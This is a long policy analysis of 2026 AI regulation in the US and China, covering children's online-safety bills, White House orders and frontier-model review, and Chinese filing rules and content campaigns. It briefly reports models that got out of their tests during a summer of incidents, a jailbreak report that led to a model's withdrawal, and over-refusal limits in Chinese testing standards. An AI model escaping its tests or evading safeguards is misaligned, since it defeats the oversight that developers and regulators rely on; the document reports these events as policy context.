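The House put its child-safety proposals into one package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, and passed it on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, which the bill cleared by 11 votes. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first vote by the full House on children's online safety.

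Most of the package deals with social media, games and personal data. One part would require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and another would update the federal law on children's online privacy. The AI provisions are a small part of the package. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) lists what they would require of a chatbot talking to a minor. The chatbot would have to disclose that it is not a person, at the start and whenever the child asks, and could not claim to be a licensed professional such as a therapist. It would also have to give details of a suicide and crisis hotline and suggest a break after three hours.

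Companies would also need "reasonable policies" on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. These requirements would not stop a company from designing a companion chatbot to keep a lonely 13-year-old talking. The package also orders a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health, so Congress would be regulating while it gathers the evidence.

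The FTC would enforce the package, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Critics of an earlier version, including attorneys general, had objected that it would override state laws on the same subjects, but the version that passed lets states set stricter rules.

### The Senate's rival bills

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills by voice vote. One was the Senate's version of KOSA. Another would order a study of the risks of AI toys and a plan for possible rules. The other two concern chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved another chatbot bill, the GUARD Act, in April, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

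| Bill | Main chatbot rules for minors | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, crisis-line details, advice to take a break after three hours | Passed the House |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent for accounts, family accounts, alerts to parents about suicidal children on linked accounts | Cleared Senate Commerce Committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising, limits on how long a chatbot keeps memories of a child | Cleared Senate Commerce Committee |
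| GUARD Act | Age verification, restrictions on companions that simulate relationships, criminal penalties for sexually explicit chatbots | Cleared Senate Judiciary Committee |

The bills differ on who should protect a child. The CHATBOT Act relies on parents, which makes sense for a family that uses the controls but does little for a child whose parents never use them. Alerts to parents could save a suicidal teenager's life, but they could also discourage a teenager who is afraid of a parent from confiding at all. The GUARD Act makes the company responsible and would restrict the product itself.

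Senators weakened some of the proposals in committee. The Youth AI Privacy Act lost the provision that would have let individuals sue, according to *Senate Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. Without that provision, families would depend on officials to enforce the law.

### The dispute over a duty of care

The House and Senate disagree most about the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Senate's KOSA would make platforms "exercise reasonable care" when designing any feature, to prevent and reduce listed harms to minors. The House text would require reasonable policies and procedures that "address" a shorter list of harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026).

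Suppose a video app keeps recommending extreme diets to a girl with an eating disorder. The Senate bill's list includes eating disorders, depression and anxiety, so officials could ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing its recommendations. The House list covers threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, and financial scams. It does not include eating disorders, so the girl's case would fall outside it even if the design was careless.

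Supporters consider the House version almost worthless without the duty. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who sponsors KOSA with the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, called the revised House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Mary Graw Leary, a law professor quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), fears that the House bill would shield social media companies in court. The bill partly guards against this by preserving state laws on injuries and defective products, but a company could still argue to a jury that it behaved reasonably because it met the federal standard.

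The House sponsors defend the KIDS Act as a compromise that could pass. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said that states could add their own duty of care. That is a fair reply as long as states keep this power. But Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that the White House was also seeking a law to preempt some state AI laws, and a later law could take away the power that the KIDS Act leaves to states.

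### Where the bills stood in December

None of these bills had become law by early December. According to Kaamel, the Senate received the KIDS Act in July and sent it to the Commerce Committee. The committee's own bills still needed a full Senate vote. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it attractive to supporters of proposals that cannot pass alone.

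The Senate's proposed changes to that bill include the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue online services that recklessly host child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or help people commit related crimes. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) notes that the House's defence bill lacks the provision and that negotiators had not published a final text by 5 December. Civil liberties groups fear that companies would weaken end-to-end encryption, which prevents a service from reading its users' messages, to reduce the risk of lawsuits. That risk depends largely on whether a court would consider it reckless to offer a service that cannot inspect their messages.

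Supporters of frontier rules can point out that bills to protect children have stalled too. KOSA and the children's privacy bill have been before Congress in various forms for more than four years, and neither has yet become law despite known victims and a 91-to-3 vote. Doubts about whether frontier risks are real therefore cannot be the only reason Congress has not passed a frontier statute.

### Do age checks threaten everyone's privacy?

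A company can apply a rule for children only if it knows which users are children. Several parts of the KIDS Act, including those on chatbots, apply when a company knew or "should have known" that a user was a minor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expects companies to protect themselves by asking everyone for proof of age. Its analyst Joe Mullin, quoted by Roll Call, predicts more use of driving licences, passports and face scans. An adult might then have to show identification before asking a chatbot about an illness, and a hacker could steal the records.

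The bill's defenders can answer that it does not require companies to collect age information they don't already have, except on pornography sites. This is only partly convincing, because a company facing penalties may collect the information anyway. Other parts of the bill use a narrower standard, applying only if a company knows that a user is a minor or deliberately avoids finding out. Using that standard here would reduce the pressure to collect information, but it would also reward companies for not looking very hard.

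Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology think tank ITIF, proposes an alternative in which a parent would mark a child's phone or computer once, and the device would then tell apps and websites that the user is underage. Adults would not have to prove their age. But because the marking is optional, the children who may need protection most, those with inattentive parents, would often go without it.

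Some protections avoid the privacy problem of age checks because they apply to everybody. A chatbot can tell every user that it is software and give a crisis number to anyone who mentions suicide. Victims of any age can use the Take It Down Act, so it does not depend on age checks either. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against bans and parental controls for minors than against removing deepfakes.

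### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including much that upsets people. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute told Liu that the Senate's KOSA would let the government define protected content as dangerous to minors. Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the Youth AI Privacy Act, warned in a statement from his Senate office (2026) that officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ young people, and accused the FTC of already targeting transgender children.

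KOSA's supporters reply that it regulates product design, not what users say. That distinction works for endless scrolling or late-night notifications, but it is harder to maintain for recommendations, because a company that fears being blamed for a user's eating disorder may hide every post on the subject, including advice from people who have recovered.

Courts will probably treat the provisions differently. The Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but some lower courts have struck down limits on minors' access to other platforms. The Congressional Research Service adds that rules requiring a business to disclose plain facts about its product can face a more lenient test. A chatbot's notice that it is not human seems a good candidate for that test. The duty of care, which supporters value most, is more vulnerable to challenge because its effect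 on speech would depend on how officials applied it.

### Moral panic and the state patchwork

Ambrose argues that legislators rush to protect children from every new technology and are now applying failed social media rules to chatbots. The argument has some merit, since wide use is not evidence of harm. A Common Sense Media survey cited by PYMNTS found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and most of them presumably came to no harm.

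But the charge of panic does little to weaken the basic case for acting. Ambrose also writes that recent child suicides and shootings show a clear need for effective rules, and supports measures on suicidal conversations. The dispute is over time limits, bans and age checks. The charge also applies poorly to sexual deepfakes, because the link between the tool and the injury is direct.

Civil rights groups have nearly the opposite complaint. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partners criticised the Senate package for lacking enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and data use that cover people of all ages. The criticism is fair, because a law that applies only to minors would do little for an adult who becomes delusional after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

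Companies also object to following different rules in different states. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. The National Conference of State Legislatures, counting more broadly, finds 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and the use of AI in areas such as health care. Both figures exaggerate the burden, because many bills never become law. But the enacted laws do differ, and a small developer may find it cheaper to block minors altogether than to follow each state's version.

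A national standard would solve this only if it replaced the state laws, and child-safety groups fear that outcome. The KIDS Act would leave stricter state laws in force, including any stricter parts of California's chatbot law, SB 243. Lisa Callan, who sponsored a similar law in Washington State, told reporters that national rules would be better for consistency, "but we can't wait".

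## The White House case for growth first

President Trump also wants a single national standard for AI, but mainly so that companies face fewer rules. His administration says its main aim is to keep American companies ahead of China's, and it judges rules on frontier risk and near-term harm largely by whether they would hinder that aim.

### The race with China

Trump and his advisers expect the country with the best AI to gain an economic and military advantage over the rest. American rules mostly burden American companies, so each new rule narrows their lead. A law meant to make AI safer could then leave a rival government with the most powerful systems, which would make Americans less safe.

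Officials have held this view since early in Trump's second term. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the head of the White House science office recalled that the vice president had gone to Paris a year earlier to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity". A former White House adviser interviewed in Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy* accuses the Biden administration of thinking only about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and of making American technology hard for allies to get. Allies that can't buy American AI may buy Chinese AI instead.

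The other part of the White House case is domestic economic growth. AI construction has accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Share prices slipped on the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, and Trump wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

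The race argument has some merit, because an American safety law does nothing about a careless laboratory abroad, and a country that has fallen behind will have less say over anyone's standards. But Trump also says the United States is leading "by a lot", and the larger the lead, the less a short delay matters. Some rules would also slow developers less than a limit on pace would. Chinese companies have to follow rules too, including filing requirements. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which has a great deal to lose from a slowdown, said that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

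### Are existing laws enough?

Trump also argues that the government already has the laws it needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote two days after Amodei's September essay, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Later that month, his attorney general, Todd Blanche, rejected new AI laws and pointed to existing ones (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

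General laws do have an advantage, which is that they can cover new tools without Congress having to guess what those tools will be. A fraud statute, for example, already applies to a scam that uses a cloned voice.

On 3 December the Justice Department issued a nine-page memo explaining how it would apply such laws to companies. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the department promises to prosecute AI misconduct but declines to act as a "general regulator". The memo creates no new duties. Prosecutors will consider whether executives understood the risks and put controls in place. Telling an AI system to follow the law won't be enough on its own, but prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed.

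Under the memo, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors will look for people who willfully took part or chose not to know. This approach works for a man who publishes a fake nude of a colleague, because he meant to do it, but works poorly for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which can happen without anyone intending it. Existing criminal law therefore covers near-term harms much better than loss of control.

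### The December 2025 order against state laws

States kept passing AI laws while the federal government held back, and Trump set out to stop them. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He complains that start-ups struggle with 50 sets of rules, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some laws push ideological bias into AI models. As an example of such bias, he cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thinks may force models to give false answers.

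Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order pressures states instead. It requires the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary must list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

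The order also directs officials to look for federal rules that could override state ones. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national standard for what AI developers report and disclose, which could displace transparency laws like SB 53. The FTC must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. Two White House advisers must draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state laws that conflict with the president's policy.

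Only that last step could reliably override state laws. Whoever sues has to show that a particular state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and few federal laws mention AI. Federal money may matter more than lawsuits, since a state that depends on grants might drop a bill before anyone sues.

### Why child safety got an exemption

Section 8 of the order says the proposal to Congress must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, but it makes no such exemption for laws on frontier safety. This difference alone does not show that the White House takes catastrophe less seriously than harm to children.

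The rest of the list makes that reading doubtful. Section 8 also exempts from preemption most state laws on data centres and computing infrastructure, as well as states' own purchase and use of AI. Few people would count government purchasing among the gravest dangers of AI. The White House seems to have exempted subjects on which preemption would start political fights it didn't need. Child safety is one of them, since attorneys general from both parties have threatened AI companies over it.

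Sparing child-safety laws also does little to hinder the growth agenda. Requiring a chatbot to tell a teenager to take a break doesn't slow the training of the next model, but a frontier law applies to the same companies that Trump wants to win the race. There is a respectable argument for treating the two kinds of law differently, because federal agencies have the classified intelligence and the testers needed to judge a cyber weapon, and a state legislature does not. Someone could worry a good deal about frontier risk and still not want California to regulate it.

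So the exemption is decent evidence of which state laws the White House could tolerate, but weaker evidence of which harm it fears. It also limits only the proposal to Congress, and the parts of the order on lawsuits and grants contain no exception for children.

### The March 2026 framework

The White House published its legislative recommendations on 20 March 2026. They have seven parts, the first of which covers children. According to Password Protected (2026), a legal blog, the administration wants to protect minors through age checks, parental controls, limits on data collection, and features that reduce the risk of exploitation and self-harm. Under the recommendations, Congress would replace competing state regimes with a single federal standard.

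The same document warns Congress against "open-ended liability" and ambiguous standards about permissible content that could lead to excessive litigation, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That warning is hard to reconcile with the duty of care in the Senate's KOSA, which supporters value because it does not list every careless design in advance.

EPIC calls the child protections unclear and inadequate, and thinks they do more to limit companies' obligations than to protect anyone. In *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's analysis, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) are less critical, but they also find that the framework lacks detail and doesn't reconcile its competing ideas.

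### The Great American AI Act

Preemption is easier to defend if Congress replaces the state laws with federal rules. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, would require audits of frontier developers and, in return, freeze state AI laws for three years.

The bargain would give companies relief from the patchwork of state laws, and give people worried about catastrophe outside checks from the only government that can apply them nationwide. But a freeze would stop states from going beyond the federal minimum, which Amodei wants them to be free to do, and three years is a long time if new dangers can appear within months.

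Families would have even less reason to accept this trade. Auditing a developer's defences against biological misuse does not protect a child who depends on a companion chatbot, so a freeze that covered chatbot laws would remove protections for children in exchange for a safeguard against a different risk.

Congress has not passed the draft. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, is a narrower version of the same bargain and leaves state laws protecting minors in place.

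### Mythos and the June order

By the time of that draft, Anthropic's Mythos model had already changed attitudes in Washington. Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026 over safety concerns. Mythos belonged to a new class of models that find security flaws in software very quickly and precisely. Such a model helps defenders repair their systems, but it would help attackers just as much.

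A government focused on China could recognise this danger, since the attacker could be a rival state. Within weeks, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Kevin Hassett, then Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Tech Brew (2026) thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also helped force the change, and notes that many of the ideas under discussion came from the Biden order Trump had revoked.

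The planned review dismayed some of Trump's allies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "arguably more intrusive" than what it replaced. Trump seems to have shared the concern. According to Just Security, he withdrew a draft order in May, hours before the signing ceremony, because it might slow American companies in the race with China.

The version he signed on 2 June kept early access voluntary and limited it to 30 days before release, down from 90 in a leaked version of the May draft. Officials were to develop tests to identify which "covered frontier models" pose a heightened cyber risk. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence, clearance or permit.

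Critics at Just Security praise the tests as a good basis for a mandatory system but regret that Trump would not make the review binding. The order also focuses on cyberattacks and other threats to national security, so a developer could cooperate fully without showing anyone how its chatbot responds to children.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Officials turned to compulsion ten days into the voluntary approach. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Both models were available again by 1 July.

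Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Officials had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous, and they acted after customers had started using this one. According to Transformer, it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Suspicion of the second motive is understandable, because the Pentagon had been trying to label Anthropic's models a security risk.

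OpenAI avoided a similar clash by cooperating. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, but said this should not become the "long-term default". The same day, Anthropic announced that it could release Mythos 5 to a small approved group. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The administration makes the same argument against regulation.

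For Trump, though, the episode showed that existing powers work. He boasted in September that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He is partly right, since officials did take a model off the market within days without a new statute. But they used an export law, which would be poorly suited to a danger that came from an American user or from the model itself.

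### The September Accord

After a summer of incidents in which models got out of their tests, Trump turned to the companies. On 29 September he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
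- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the voluntary Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories left room for future laws. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

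The text originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it has examined a model.

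Even so, the Accord is odd for a government that dismisses frontier risk. Its outside audits and board oversight resemble what supporters of the FRONTIER Act want, but it lacks the penalties they want. The Justice Department's December memo also cites the Accord's approach to internal controls, so prosecutors may come to treat its promises as a sign of what a careful company does.

### Is this a licensing system?

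Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. The order may disclaim licences, but a company that has seen the government pull Anthropic's models is unlikely to refuse a request for early access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

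The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | Ordinary licence | Frontier models since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for permission | Set by law | Disclaimed in the order, though officials have restricted releases |
| Conditions | Published | Secret |
| Sanction for going ahead | Fixed penalty | Possible export controls or other pressure |
| Way to challenge a refusal | Hearing or court | No published procedure |

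Conner is right that officials have the main power a licensing system would give them. Twice in June, a leading developer limited who could use a new model because officials wanted it to. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a system, and one involved a company already in a dispute with the administration. "Licensing" may also be too generous a term, because a licensed company knows what it has to prove and, once it has proved it, has some protection against officials who change their minds.

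### Secret promises

The best objection to the administration's approach is that outsiders cannot check it. The testing framework is still secret, and Conner lists basic unanswered questions, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether participating developers can still share models with foreign governments.

In a letter of 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce a request for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe, because the test was easy or because its maker had connections in the White House.

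Londono (2026) raises a related libertarian concern in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, arguing that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected speech. An official who can delay a model for unstated reasons could also pressure its maker over the model's political answers.

The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that developers are responsible for safety. Sacks made the second point in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* and said of public fears, "I think this is becoming a panic." These replies answer calls for heavier regulation, but they don't explain the secrecy. If the fears are exaggerated, publishing the test results would be a good way to calm them.

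A better defence of secrecy is that detailed cyber tests could show attackers what to look for. That justifies classifying the test questions, but not hiding which models the framework covers, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it, because publishing those details wouldn't help attackers.

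## China's case for controlling AI where it reaches the public

The American testing framework is secret, but anyone can read the rules that a Chinese chatbot must meet, and the CAC publishes lists of services that have completed its filing process. The rules apply mainly to products offered to the public, so a company that trains a model and uses it only internally has far fewer duties than one that offers a simple chatbot to millions of people.

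### Agile governance

The official argument starts from the dilemma that a government acts too late if it waits for major damage but holds back innovation if it treats every uncertainty as an immediate threat, as Caixin Global sets out in a commentary on both countries. China therefore aims to develop the industry and its safeguards at the same time, as it has since a 2017 plan from the State Council, the country's cabinet.

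Xue Lan of Tsinghua University calls the approach "agile governance". Officials write a narrow rule for each kind of product as its problems appear, rather than waiting for one comprehensive statute, and they add or revise rules as the technology changes. More general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information apply to all these products.

The CAC's campaigns pay particular attention to protecting children and to protecting older people from false advertising that uses AI-made presenters. Officials also treat some fakes as threats to social order. A fake video of a flood can frighten a whole city before anyone corrects it, even though no single victim would have reason to complain.

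Growth is also part of this thinking. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, reports that the legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in party circles. On this view, a rule that cripples Chinese AI companies makes the country less safe. The White House reasons in much the same way about American companies.

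The claim that industry and safeguards developed "in parallel" seems to fit the 2017 plan better than what officials did next. Singer and Sheehan find heavy investment and minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, and the main AI rules came afterwards.

The claim to speed is better supported. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all their training data and everything their models produced was true and accurate, which nobody could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and by July the CAC had published a softer version. In July 2026 alone, China introduced rules or guidelines on AI ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots, according to the lawyer Sarah Zhao in *China's new AI rules*.

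The CAC can act quickly because its rules don't need a vote in the legislature. A comprehensive AI law does need one, and has been much slower. China put off its plans for such a law after ChatGPT appeared, and in July 2026 the state planning commission was still talking of speeding it up, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The narrow rules also leave gaps. Caixin Global concedes that China's tools are less developed for problems such as lost jobs, which labour law would have to address.

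### From recommendation algorithms to labels

China began by regulating the algorithms that choose what people see in a news feed, a video app or an online shop. Party officials worried that personalised feeds would push aside the top stories they had approved. Rules in force since March 2022 require providers of influential algorithms to file them with regulators and carry out a safety assessment. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, list the other duties. A provider must let users switch off personalised recommendations and explain the basic logic behind them. It may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and it must offer a mode for minors that limits content and time.

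The rules partly worked. Platforms added the switch, but Singer and Sheehan consider the requirement that algorithms "actively transmit positive energy" too vague to enforce. The most durable result was the registry of algorithms, which the CAC later adapted for chatbots.

China next regulated deepfakes, through rules on "deep synthesis" that took effect in January 2023. The term covers generated text, speech, music and virtual characters as well as altered faces. The rules apply to both the company that runs an app and the company that supplies the technology behind it, and both may have to file their algorithms. Apps must label what they generate and register users under their real names. A service that edits faces or voices must also remind users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice they alter.

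The rules on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, cover chatbots and image generators that companies offer to the public in China. They exempt research and internal use. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, signed them second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order indicates influence in the Chinese government, so the commission had evidently gained a larger say in AI rules.

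The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, extend the labelling duty to AI-made content generally. A visible label shows viewers that a picture, video or text is AI-generated. Software can read a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. Social platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and mark any post that has one. If a user generates a video in one app and posts it in another without saying it is AI-generated, the second app should still be able to warn viewers.

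### Launching a chatbot

China requires companies to file AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most public chatbots. A company that has trained its own chatbot applies through the local office of the CAC before releasing it. A company that builds its app on another company's filed model only has to register with that office, which spares small developers from repeating tests that the model's maker has already done.

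Before filing, the company assesses its model, either by itself or through an outside assessor. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* lists 31 risks to test for. They include calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of a person's privacy or reputation. The version of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard the following year, set these thresholds:

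| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Automated review of training data | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

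The company must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of the material in it is illegal or harmful.

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass, so the pass marks are less strict than they may look. The last row is there because a cautious company might otherwise train its chatbot to refuse anything that sounds political. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refused to discuss those subjects would fail.

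The CAC also makes its own checks. Singer and Sheehan describe specialised teams that audit models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, and must label the chatbot's output. Huawei's app store now checks for both filing and labels, so an unfiled app may never reach the store's customers.

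By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Filings have risen every year. Singer and Sheehan give 64 for 2023 and 238 for 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025. Subtracting these from the total leaves 497 for the first ten months of 2026.

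Filing has not stopped Chinese companies from launching AI products, which supports the official claim that regulation and growth can go together. It is harder to tell how demanding the process is, because the CAC lists only the services that passed, not those that failed or were withdrawn.

### What the CAC removes

The CAC enforces these rules largely through campaigns. It announces a list of targets, and its local offices pass instructions to the platforms in their area. The platforms find and delete the material, and the CAC publishes the totals.

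The 2025 campaign targeted face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels (Xinhua, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). In Shanghai it also covered tools that undress people in photographs with one click (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025). Officials there told platforms to remove unauthorised AI products, which is more than the FTC asked of American nudify companies. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties for unlabelled AI-generated material, including fabricated stories and impersonations (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026).

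A four-month campaign that began in April 2026 had more targets, including disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature, and low-grade material that officials call "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The first phase dealt mostly with products. Officials looked for models that had not been filed with regulators, weak safety filters, and "data poisoning", the planting of false or harmful material in a model's training data. They took down nine open-source datasets and opened a channel for public complaints, according to the CAC's account in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

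The second phase focused on content. The CAC's examples include accounts that used face swaps to show public figures kissing or dancing, and chatbot characters with pornographic pictures and conversations (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026). In November the CAC reported on another cleanup, aimed at the use of AI copies of well-known people to sell goods or attract followers (National Business Daily, *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题 处置账号3961个*, 2026).

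| Announced | Target | AI products | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Face-swapping, voice cloning, missing labels | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | No figure | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| July 2026 | 2026 campaign, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 2026 campaign, second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 |
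| November 2026 | AI copies of public figures | No figure | Over 47,000 | 3,961 |

Companies that refuse to correct their products face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The CAC does not give the size of any fine in its summaries of the 2026 campaign, so outsiders cannot compare the penalties with American ones.

These totals are enormous compared with the public record of the Take It Down Act, but they need careful interpretation because some probably overlap. They are also inconsistent. *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, gives a figure for one type of violation that is nearly four times the number of accounts in the whole first phase of the 2026 campaign, so the two figures must measure different things.

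Local figures raise a similar doubt. In June 2025 Shanghai alone reported more than 820,000 deleted posts, about 85% of the national total that the CAC announced a week later. Shanghai supervises some large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, but a share that high still means that either platforms elsewhere deleted very little or the Shanghai and national offices counted differently. A year later, platforms in the city removed another 1.74 million posts in about a month, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026).

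More importantly, a count of deletions measures effort rather than results. The rise from under a million items in 2025 to more than 11 million in 2026 could reflect more AI-made content, more diligent platforms or a longer list of targets. The CAC doesn't estimate how much harmful material stays online or report how quickly victims get help. The FTC hasn't published removal rates either, so neither government has shown that fewer people are getting hurt.

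### Labels and removal requests

Labelling at the source works better against deception, and removal on a victim's complaint, as under the Take It Down Act, works better against humiliation, so a country that worries about both harms needs both tools. A label is there before anyone complains, so it can warn a pensioner who would not suspect that the doctor in an advertisement is computer-made. It does much less for a schoolgirl in a fake nude, because classmates who know the picture is fake may pass it round anyway. The boy who made it can also crop out the visible label and strip the hidden one. Removal takes the picture down whether or not it is labelled, but only after the girl has found it, and probably after her classmates have seen it.

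### The draft regulation on minors

On 18 September 2026 the CAC published a draft regulation on minors' use of the internet. The draft has 25 articles and sets different rules for different ages, according to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026). It would bar anyone under 16 from hosting a livestream and would require platforms to show younger viewers livestreams in a special mode for minors. Other provisions cover identifying underage users, reviewing content and managing algorithms.

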